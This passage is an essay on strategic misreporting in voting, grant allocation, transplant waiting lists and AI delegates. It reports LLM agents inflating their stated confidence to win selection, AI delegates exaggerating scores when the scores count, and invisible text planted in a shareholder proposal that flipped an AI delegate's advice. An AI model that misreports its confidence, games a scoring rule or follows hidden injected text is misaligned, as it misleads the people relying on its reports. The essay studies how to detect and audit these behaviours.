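| Two people | X, Y, Z | X, Y, Z |
| One person | Z, X, Y | Z, X, Y |

With honest rankings, X wins because it beats Y by 3 to 2 and Z by 4 to 1. If Y's two supporters both move X to last place, X still beats Y by 3 to 2, but Z now beats X by 3 to 2 and Y beats Z by 4 to 1. The two narrowest majorities are equal, so X and Y tie, and Y has a chance of winning. If only one of Y's supporters does this, X still wins. Participants answer in private, so the two would have to agree beforehand or have the same idea independently.

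The Schulze method protects against near-copies, because adding another version of a statement doesn't split its support. This is useful when a language model writes the options, since it often produces many versions of the same answer. Halpern and colleagues explain that such copies can change the scores in ordinary reward-model training.

The written opinions give participants more room to exaggerate. When Tessler and colleagues placed the texts on a scale from disagreement to agreement, 96% of the group statements fell within the range of the members' own opinions. In divided groups, the minority made up 29% of members on average, and its opinions had a weight of 0.29 in the first statement. If the system treats insincere opinions the same way, a participant can pull the statement towards her view by writing an opinion more extreme than the one she holds, much as she could under averaging.

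The minority's weight rose to 0.36 after participants criticised the first statement. This gives people who dislike the statement a reason to exaggerate their criticism, and people who like it a reason to criticise it from the opposite side. The final vote between two statements limits the effect of strategic criticism, because a majority can reject a revision that has moved too far and nobody gains by lying in that vote.

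### Interviewing 81,000 users

The largest of these consultations was much less structured. In March 2026, Anthropic published a study of nearly 81,000 users of its Claude models, who described how they used AI and what they hoped and feared it might do. They came from 159 countries, according to Anthropic's *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026). In Anthropic's *Societal Impacts*, the team that runs such research says its findings lead to changes in Claude's behaviour, new tests and product improvements.

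Anthropic presents this as a qualitative study, not a vote, so participants had no scoring formula to exploit. The simplest strategy would be to describe one's concern in the strongest terms and persuade others to mention it too. A concern raised by 1% of participants comes from about 810 people, so another 1,000 people acting together could more than double that number and make the concern look much more common than it is.

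### When the result matters more

People may have had little reason to exaggerate in these consultations, even though a few votes could sometimes change the result. In the 2023 vote, the 275 statements received about 140 votes each on average. A statement supported by 61 out of 70 people in one group and 60 out of 70 in the other has a score of 0.747. If two people in the second group stop agreeing, the score falls to 0.722, which is below the cut-off. Participants also had to cast at least 30 votes before they could add a statement, but Huang and colleagues describe no upper limit on votes. Someone who voted on all 275 statements would have cast about seven times as many votes as the average participant.

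Participants could gain little, however, because the rules went into an experimental model. The rules for developers' main products matter much more. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution*, for example, directly shapes the behaviour of its general-access models. Frazier (2026), in *Who Writes the AI Constitution?*, calls such documents the point where people have the most leverage over how AI systems behave. If a public vote determined their contents, then companies, political campaigns and religious groups would have good reason to learn the voting rule and tell their supporters how to answer.

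How easily an organised group can sway a consultation depends on who can take part. If a campaign had 100,000 supporters among the roughly 260 million American adults, a random sample of 1,000 adults would include fewer than one of them on average. If the same 100,000 people joined an open consultation, they could outnumber all the participants in Anthropic's study. Random selection is therefore a strong defence against organised groups, though it doesn't stop individual participants from exaggerating. The defence is weaker in practice because survey companies usually recruit from people who have signed up, and a campaign could ask its supporters to sign up. Conitzer and colleagues point out that online votes also need protection against people who vote from several accounts.

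### Keeping the rule secret

Conitzer and colleagues accept that people might manipulate a vote less if they don't know the voting rule or other people's preferences, but warn that organisers often can't guarantee this ignorance, just as computer engineers can't rely on attackers not knowing how a system works. The essay on the Habermas Machine adds that some people may learn to manipulate such a system through repeated use, even if they don't understand exactly how it works.

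Keeping the rule secret also doesn't stop simple exaggeration. Someone who rates replies from 0 to 10 can guess that a lower rating will hurt a reply, whether the developer uses the average or something similar. Secrecy works better against complicated strategies that depend on the details of the formula, such as switching opinion groups.

If organisers keep their data and methods secret, outsiders can't check how they reached their result. Huang and colleagues published the anonymised votes and the code they used to select statements, so anyone can recalculate the scores and question choices such as the limit of 95 ideas. But a campaign could use the same files to practise for the next consultation. If the organisers had kept everything secret, they could have chosen a cut-off that excluded rules they disliked without participants knowing.

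Organisers can avoid part of this conflict by publishing the rule beforehand but withholding the running totals until voting ends. Participants then know how their votes will count but not which statements are close to the cut-off, so it is harder for Olga to know which acceptable statements to reject. Withholding the totals works less well if the consultation is repeated every year, because last year's results show roughly which statements will be close.

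### Whether deliberation makes people more honest

Discussion might reduce exaggeration by making people explain their views and hear other people's, but it can also encourage it. Tessler and colleagues note that some people may adopt extreme views in an open debate to gain influence. Their system instead collects each person's views in private, which may help people speak freely but also means that nobody in the group can challenge a person who exaggerates.

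The Habermas Machine brought participants closer together. Participants rated their position on each issue before and after the discussion. Groups became less evenly split, with the gap between the percentages on the two sides growing by about eight points on average. In the first of three sets of groups, the share that agreed unanimously rose from 23% to 39%. Groups whose members only read and rated one another's opinions did not converge.

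These results show that people changed their answers, but not that they became more honest. The position ratings had no effect on the group's statement, so participants had no strategic reason to exaggerate them at either stage. Someone who moved towards the group may have found its arguments convincing or wanted to fit in.

Deliberation could also make it easier to answer strategically, because people learn what the others want and which options have a chance, and a strategic voter needs to know both. The essay on the Habermas Machine treats it as an open question whether people would take part in good faith if the political stakes were real.

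An experiment could test this with assigned targets, like those in Puppe and Rollmann's budget experiment. Some groups would deliberate before reporting and others would not. If deliberation makes people more honest, reports from the groups that deliberated should be closer to the targets, though the result might not carry over to people's own opinions.

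## Representatives and AI agents who report for others

Many people have someone else report their preferences. Towns send delegates to regional councils, patients rely on doctors to describe how urgently they need treatment, and some people now ask AI agents how to vote. A representative can exaggerate on behalf of the people they represent, but those people can also get the same result without anyone lying, by choosing a representative who sincerely holds a more extreme view than they do.

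Suppose five towns set a shared budget by averaging the figures their delegates propose. The towns want 20, 30, 40, 60 and 90, and every delegate honestly proposes the figure they personally think best. If each town sends someone who shares its view, the result is 48. The town that wants 60 can get closer to its figure by sending someone who wants 100, which raises the result to 56.

This is called strategic delegation. In this version of Renault and Trannoy's averaging game, each town chooses a delegate instead of a number. If delegates are always honest, choosing a delegate amounts to choosing a report. Every town therefore picks a delegate at an extreme and the result is 40, the same as when people report for themselves, so even a perfectly enforced ban on lying wouldn't change the outcome.

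Elections can also produce such delegates. If residents of the fourth town must choose between a candidate who wants 60 and one who wants 100, they are choosing between a result of 48 and one of 56. Everyone who wants a result above 52 should vote for the second candidate, even if hardly anyone in town wants 100.

If delegates themselves exaggerate, a town gains nothing by sending one whose target differs from its own. A delegate who wants 60 will propose 100 anyway, and by Renault and Trannoy's formula the result is still 40. Under a strategyproof rule such as the median of the proposals, a town does best to send an honest delegate who shares its view.

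### Doctors and the waiting list for hearts

In the United States, patients who need a new heart join a waiting list that gives priority to the most urgent cases. Hospitals supply the evidence of urgency, but their duty is to their own patients, not to others on the list. Until 2018, the list had three broad tiers. Most candidates were in the top tier, according to *Outcomes of extracorporeal membrane oxygenation following the 2018 adult heart allocation policy*, so the tiers did little to identify who needed a heart most.

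In October 2018, a new rule introduced six statuses for patients awaiting a heart transplant, based partly on the device that keeps their blood circulating. Patients with a balloon pump, a temporary device inserted through an artery, could now get status 2 if they met strict criteria. *Bridging Over Troubled Waters* reports that the use of balloon pumps for patients awaiting a transplant then rose by more than 300%. In *Impact of the new heart allocation policy*, most patients with certain heart muscle diseases or congenital heart disease had status 4 when they joined the list. They tended to have status 2 by the time they got a heart, apparently because doctors had given them balloon pumps.

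These figures show that treatment changed along with the rule, but they don't show how many patients got a pump they didn't need. Hospitals can also request an exception for a patient who doesn't meet the standard criteria by arguing that the case is just as urgent. The patient gets the higher status immediately, and a regional board reviews the request afterwards. *High Rate of Transplantation Prior to Review of Status Exception Requests* (Ahn, Nakayama and colleagues, 2025) examined these requests between October 2018 and the end of 2023.

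| | Number |
|---|---|
| Adults who joined the waiting list | 38,594 |
| Patients with at least one exception request | 8,269 |
| Requests, including extensions | 21,596 |
| Share of requests approved | 96.9% |
| Patients who got a heart before the board received the request | 2,087 |
| Those among them whose request the board later denied | 115 |

About a quarter of the patients with requests therefore had a new heart before the board could begin its review. The 115 whose requests later failed had moved ahead of 7,381 other candidates, by a conservative estimate, and 117 of those candidates died or became too ill for a transplant within six weeks. Sixty-seven of the 115 had received their hearts at status 2, and 51 of these would otherwise have had status 4 or 6.

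A hospital that never asks for exceptions puts its own patients behind those of hospitals that do. The share of candidates for whom a hospital requested one ranged from 0% to 100%, so a patient's place on the list depended partly on how often their hospital asked.

Some exceptions are justified, because the standard criteria can miss patients in real danger. *Are exceptions justified in the current heart allocation system?* compares how often patients with exceptions and patients who met the standard criteria died while waiting. In statuses 1 and 2, patients with exceptions died less often, which suggests that hospitals overstated the urgency of some cases. In statuses 3 and 4, they died more often. The study concludes that exceptions put patients in roughly the right status overall, because even in the top two statuses, their death rate was much closer to the rate for their own status than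 to the rates for lower ones.

Ahn and colleagues recommend reviewing requests before they take effect. The national board for liver transplants has done this since 2019. After it started, decisions came faster and approval rates fell, with no effect on deaths among waiting patients. Such review is possible because a board can examine the medical evidence of urgency.

### Recommenders who advise a funder

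A funder can also ask several advisers how useful money would be to different charities. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *S-Process for making grant recommendations* describes a system in which four to twelve advisers, called recommenders, work with funders through a shared app. Each recommender gives every application a marginal utility function, which shows how useful an extra dollar would be depending on how much the charity has already received. In earlier rounds, recommenders set the value of the first dollar, the amount beyond which more money is useless, and the shape of the curve in between.

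The funder decides how much money each recommender directs. The app then takes the recommenders in turn, each time giving $1,000 to the charity where that recommender's function assigns it the highest value. A recommender gains nothing by multiplying all their numbers by ten, because the app compares each recommender's numbers only with that recommender's other numbers.

But recommenders can gain by hiding their enthusiasm for a charity that someone else will fund. Suppose Uma and Vik each direct $100,000, and there are three charities that can each use $100,000. Uma and Vik both value charity A at 3 points per $1,000. Uma also values charity B at 2 points per $1,000, and Vik values charity C at 2.

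| | To A | To B | To C | Uma's points | Vik's points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both are honest | $100,000 | $50,000 | $50,000 | 400 | 400 |
| Uma claims that A is worthless | $100,000 | $100,000 | $0 | 500 | 300 |
| Both claim that A is worthless | $0 | $100,000 | $100,000 | 200 | 200 |

Uma gains by leaving Vik to pay for A, but if both try this, the charity they like best gets nothing.

The curves can also give recommenders a reason to overstate how much money a charity can use. Suppose a recommender thinks a charity can use $200,000, so she values the first dollar at 1 point and lets the value fall in a straight line to 0 at $200,000. If her budget runs out when the best remaining use of a dollar is worth half a point, the charity gets only $100,000. It would have got the full $200,000 if she had drawn the line to reach 0 at $400,000. Applicants likewise gain by asking for a lot and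 making a credible case that they could spend it.

A recommender in an earlier round, which gave away $9.6 million, wrote that there were plenty of opportunities to be strategic but everyone seemed to be trying to report honestly. Recommenders discussed their reasons with one another, and anyone who exploited the system too openly risked directing less money and not being invited back. Another participant thought the process gave evaluators less reason to be dishonest than other systems. Both noted that a single enthusiastic recommender can get a project funded even if the others dislike it.

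The 2025 round had twelve recommenders and recommended $34.33 million in grants, according to the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement*. About a tenth of this came from a simulated "Synthetic Mean Recommender", which averages everyone's functions after weighting them to give each person equal influence. The average takes account of broad support, but it resembles the rescaled sums discussed earlier, so a recommender may be able to pull it towards a favourite charity by giving other charities lower values. This could affect a lot of money, as the fund expected its 2026 round to distribute $20–40 million.

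### Experts with a stake in the decision

Advisers may also misreport facts to influence a decision. *Belief Elicitation from Agents with Competing Incentives* (Wüthrich, York and Parkes) describes a hypothetical city that asks experts how likely a severe flood is and invests more in barriers if their average answer is higher. An expert with ties to a construction company gains by overstating the risk. The city can wait to see whether a flood happens and pay the experts according to their accuracy, but no finite payment completely removes the incentive to misreport.

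Suppose the city asks five experts and invests $10 million times their average probability. One of them earns a cent for every dollar the city invests. If she raises her reported probability by d, the investment rises by $2 million × d and she earns $20,000 × d. Suppose the city also pays each expert

$100,000 × (1 − (report − outcome)²),

where the outcome is 1 if there is a flood and 0 otherwise. Raising her report by d then costs her $100,000 × d² on average. A very small exaggeration costs almost nothing because d² is much smaller than d. She does best to set d at 0.1, so if she thinks the risk is 30%, she reports 40%. She gains $1,000 on average, and the city invests $200,000 too much.

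Wüthrich and colleagues prove that, under any payment scheme, manipulation can shift the decision by an amount of the order of

(total outside stakes / payment budget) × (sensitivity of the decision)² / (number of experts).

In the example, the sensitivity is $10 million, the amount by which the investment would rise if the average probability went from 0 to 1. The city can reduce manipulation by paying more for accuracy, reacting less to the experts' reports, or asking more experts. If it asks ten experts, with the same total budget and the same outside stakes, the excess investment falls from $200,000 to $100,000.

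If the outside stake comes from a bribe, a large enough budget can prevent manipulation entirely. Bribing the experts to change their reports would then cost the company more than the extra investment is worth to it, so it has no reason to offer a bribe.

### AI agents that compete for selection

AI agents respond to similar incentives. When several agents work on a task, a coordinating program may use their stated confidence to decide whose work to pass along. *Strategic Calibration in LLM Multi-Agent Systems* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested how this affects what agents report. For each of 200 web searches, six language-model agents each proposed a result and stated how likely it was to be relevant, on a scale from 0 to 1. The researchers then asked for this estimate again under different payoffs, with the two most confident agents to be selected.

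| What the payoff rewarded | Average rise in confidence | Eligible agents that crossed the cutoff for selection |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (a neutral repeat) | 0 | 0% |
| Selection | 0.218 | 95.8% |
| Selection and accuracy | 0.070 | 51.6% |

The accuracy score had the same form as the city's payment but involved no money. With the score, agents inflated their reports less, but more than half of the eligible agents still crossed the cutoff.

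An accuracy score alone fails because selection is all or nothing. Suppose an agent puts the chance that its result is relevant at 0.60, and it needs to report more than 0.62 to be selected. Reporting 0.63 lowers its expected accuracy score by 0.03² = 0.0009. If selection is worth 0.1 points, the exaggeration pays more than a hundred times over. In general, an agent gains by raising its report by d whenever

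value of selection > weight of the accuracy score × d².

With a weight of 1 and selection worth 0.1, an agent gains from any jump smaller than about 0.32. A weight of 100 reduces this limit to about 0.03, but no finite weight reduces it to zero, so some agents close to the cutoff will always gain by exaggerating.

Zhou and colleagues also tested compensated scoring, a method Craig Boutilier published in 2011. The coordinator deducts the value of being selected from the payoff of every agent it selects. Being selected then brings no net gain, so the agent does best to maximise its accuracy score by reporting what it believes.

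In this second experiment, the agents could use a calculator that listed the expected payoff from each possible report, but they still chose what to report. Under compensated scoring, 2.1% of eligible agents crossed the cutoff. Under the ordinary accuracy score, 75.3% did. This was more than without the calculator, probably because the agents could see that exaggerating would raise their expected payoff. A version of compensated scoring that adds a pivot payment and a reward for relevant results lowered the share to 0.8%.

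The coordinator has to know what selection is worth to an agent. When the estimate of this value was off by 5%, simulated agents that maximised their payoffs produced the same selection as honest reports only about 15% of the time under compensated scoring and 46.5% of the time with the pivot payment. The coordinator must also be able to find out whether a result was relevant. It can save work by checking a random tenth of the results and making the rewards ten times as large. This leaves the average payoff unchanged, but the payments vary at least fifteen times as much.

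Neither condition holds when people report preferences. If Ada says the garden is worth 10 to her, nothing that happens later will show whether the true number was 10 or 6. To compensate her for getting the garden, her neighbours would need to know how much she values it, which is what they are asking her.

### Language models in matching markets

Language models also seem able to identify when truthful reporting is the best strategy, at least under familiar rules. Hoshino, Kitadai and Nishino (2026), in *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?*, had GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Flash act for job seekers, students and parents. In each market, five applicants competed for five places. The models were given everyone's preferences and submitted a ranking for their applicant.

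Under deferred acceptance, the best-known rule, applicants apply to places in the order they rank them. Each place provisionally keeps the best applicant so far and rejects the rest, who then apply to the next place on their lists. No applicant can gain by misstating their ranking. An "efficiency-adjusted" version gives some applicants places they prefer, but a false ranking can then sometimes help. Random serial dictatorship is simpler. Applicants take turns in a random order, and each gets the place they rank highest among those still available, so a false ranking can't help them.

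| Rule | Can a lie help? | Honest rankings, language models | Honest rankings, people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deferred acceptance | No | 95% | about 55% |
| Efficiency-adjusted version | Sometimes | 87% | about 70% |
| Random serial dictatorship | No | 99–100% | 40–60% |

The figures for people come from earlier laboratory experiments. The comparison is most direct in the first two rows, where the models received the same explanations of the rules as the human participants. People were more honest under the rule that can reward lying, while the models were more honest under the rule that can't.

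The models often misreported under the Boston mechanism, which makes every acceptance final. An applicant who ranks a popular place first and is rejected may find that their second choice is already taken, so ranking a safer place first can help. Misreporting often got the applicant a better place under this rule, but it often left them worse off under the efficiency-adjusted rule.

The results also depended on the model and the setting. Under top trading cycles, another rule that never rewards lying, Gemini's rate of honest reporting was usually only 70–90%. Under several rules, GPT-5.2 was less honest in the job market than in the school and nursery markets, although the rules were identical. In their reasoning, the models sometimes named the rule or mentioned its dominant strategy when the instructions had done neither, so they may have been recalling textbook advice. That would help less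 with an unfamiliar rule.

If AI delegates follow incentives more closely than people do, strategyproof rules will work better with them and summed ratings worse. Many of the French voters who graded presidential candidates gave up influence to express their opinions accurately, but an AI delegate told to get its user the best result would probably give every option the top or bottom score.

### Whether a delegate should exaggerate for its user

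A user might reasonably expect an AI delegate to exaggerate if everyone else does, because an honest delegate would leave the user with less influence. Whether an exaggerated score is dishonest depends on what the organisers asked for. A 10 may be a false claim if they asked how much the user would benefit from each option, but it is just a vote if they asked for points for the options the user wants to win. Organisers can make this clear by stating which of the two they want.

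Unlike a single user, a company that runs delegates for many people sets a policy that affects people on both sides of a decision. Suppose Ann, Bo and Cy all use the same company, and their true preferences are again +6, −4 and −1, where positive numbers favor A and negative numbers favor B. If all the delegates are honest, A wins. If they all exaggerate up to a common cap, B wins. Suppose also that the three face many such decisions and take turns holding each of these preferences. Over every three decisions, each of them gets 6 − 4 − 1 = 1 point more under the honest policy than under the exaggerating one.

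They would therefore all do better if every delegate were honest, but each would still gain if only their own delegate exaggerated. Competition between companies makes an honest policy hard to maintain, since users can switch to a company whose delegates exaggerate. People like Cy, who are usually in a large majority with mild preferences, also lose under honesty, because the majority always wins when everyone exaggerates.

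A strategyproof rule removes this conflict because an honest report is also the best one for the user. Under other rules, organisers could require delegates to report preferences honestly and check whether they comply.

### Auditing a delegate's instructions

An auditor could check a delegate's instructions for orders such as "give every rival the lowest score". The auditor could also run the delegate repeatedly on the same user's preferences, telling it in some runs that its scores will decide the outcome and in others that they won't. If the scores become more extreme only when they count, the delegate is exaggerating. Zhou and colleagues used a similar comparison to measure inflated confidence. Such comparisons are much harder to make with people, because they remember their earlier answers.

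Small changes in wording can alter how an AI delegate votes, so reading its instructions is not enough to audit it. In *I Built Myself an AI Delegate*, a political scientist builds an AI adviser for shareholder votes and compares it with ISS, a firm that advises large investors. With the right instructions, the adviser agreed with ISS on more than 90% of 35 real proposals. Emphasising "long-term shareholder value" instead of "stakeholder accountability" noticeably changed how often they agreed, though either phrase would look harmless to an auditor.

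Other people can also influence a delegate without changing its instructions. The political scientist had earlier built a personal delegate to reflect his own views, and it advised him to vote against a proposal about human rights risks at Microsoft. He then added a claim to the proposal, invisible to human readers, that large investors supported it, and the delegate advised him to vote in favour. An auditor would therefore need to test the delegate on the actual proposals as well as read its instructions.

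Even a thorough audit of a delegate can't show whether the user was honest with it. If Ben tells his delegate that parking is worth 10 to him when it is worth 6, the delegate can accurately report 10 and the auditor will find nothing wrong. Organisers could ask a random sample of users to rate the options themselves and compare their answers with the delegates' scores. This would catch delegates that misrepresent what their users say, but a user who lied to the delegate can repeat the lie to the organisers.

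Users could also choose a delegate whose built-in views are more extreme than their own, as the town that wanted 60 did. They might ask the delegate only to vote for what it judges best, and it would give the same scores whether or not they counted.
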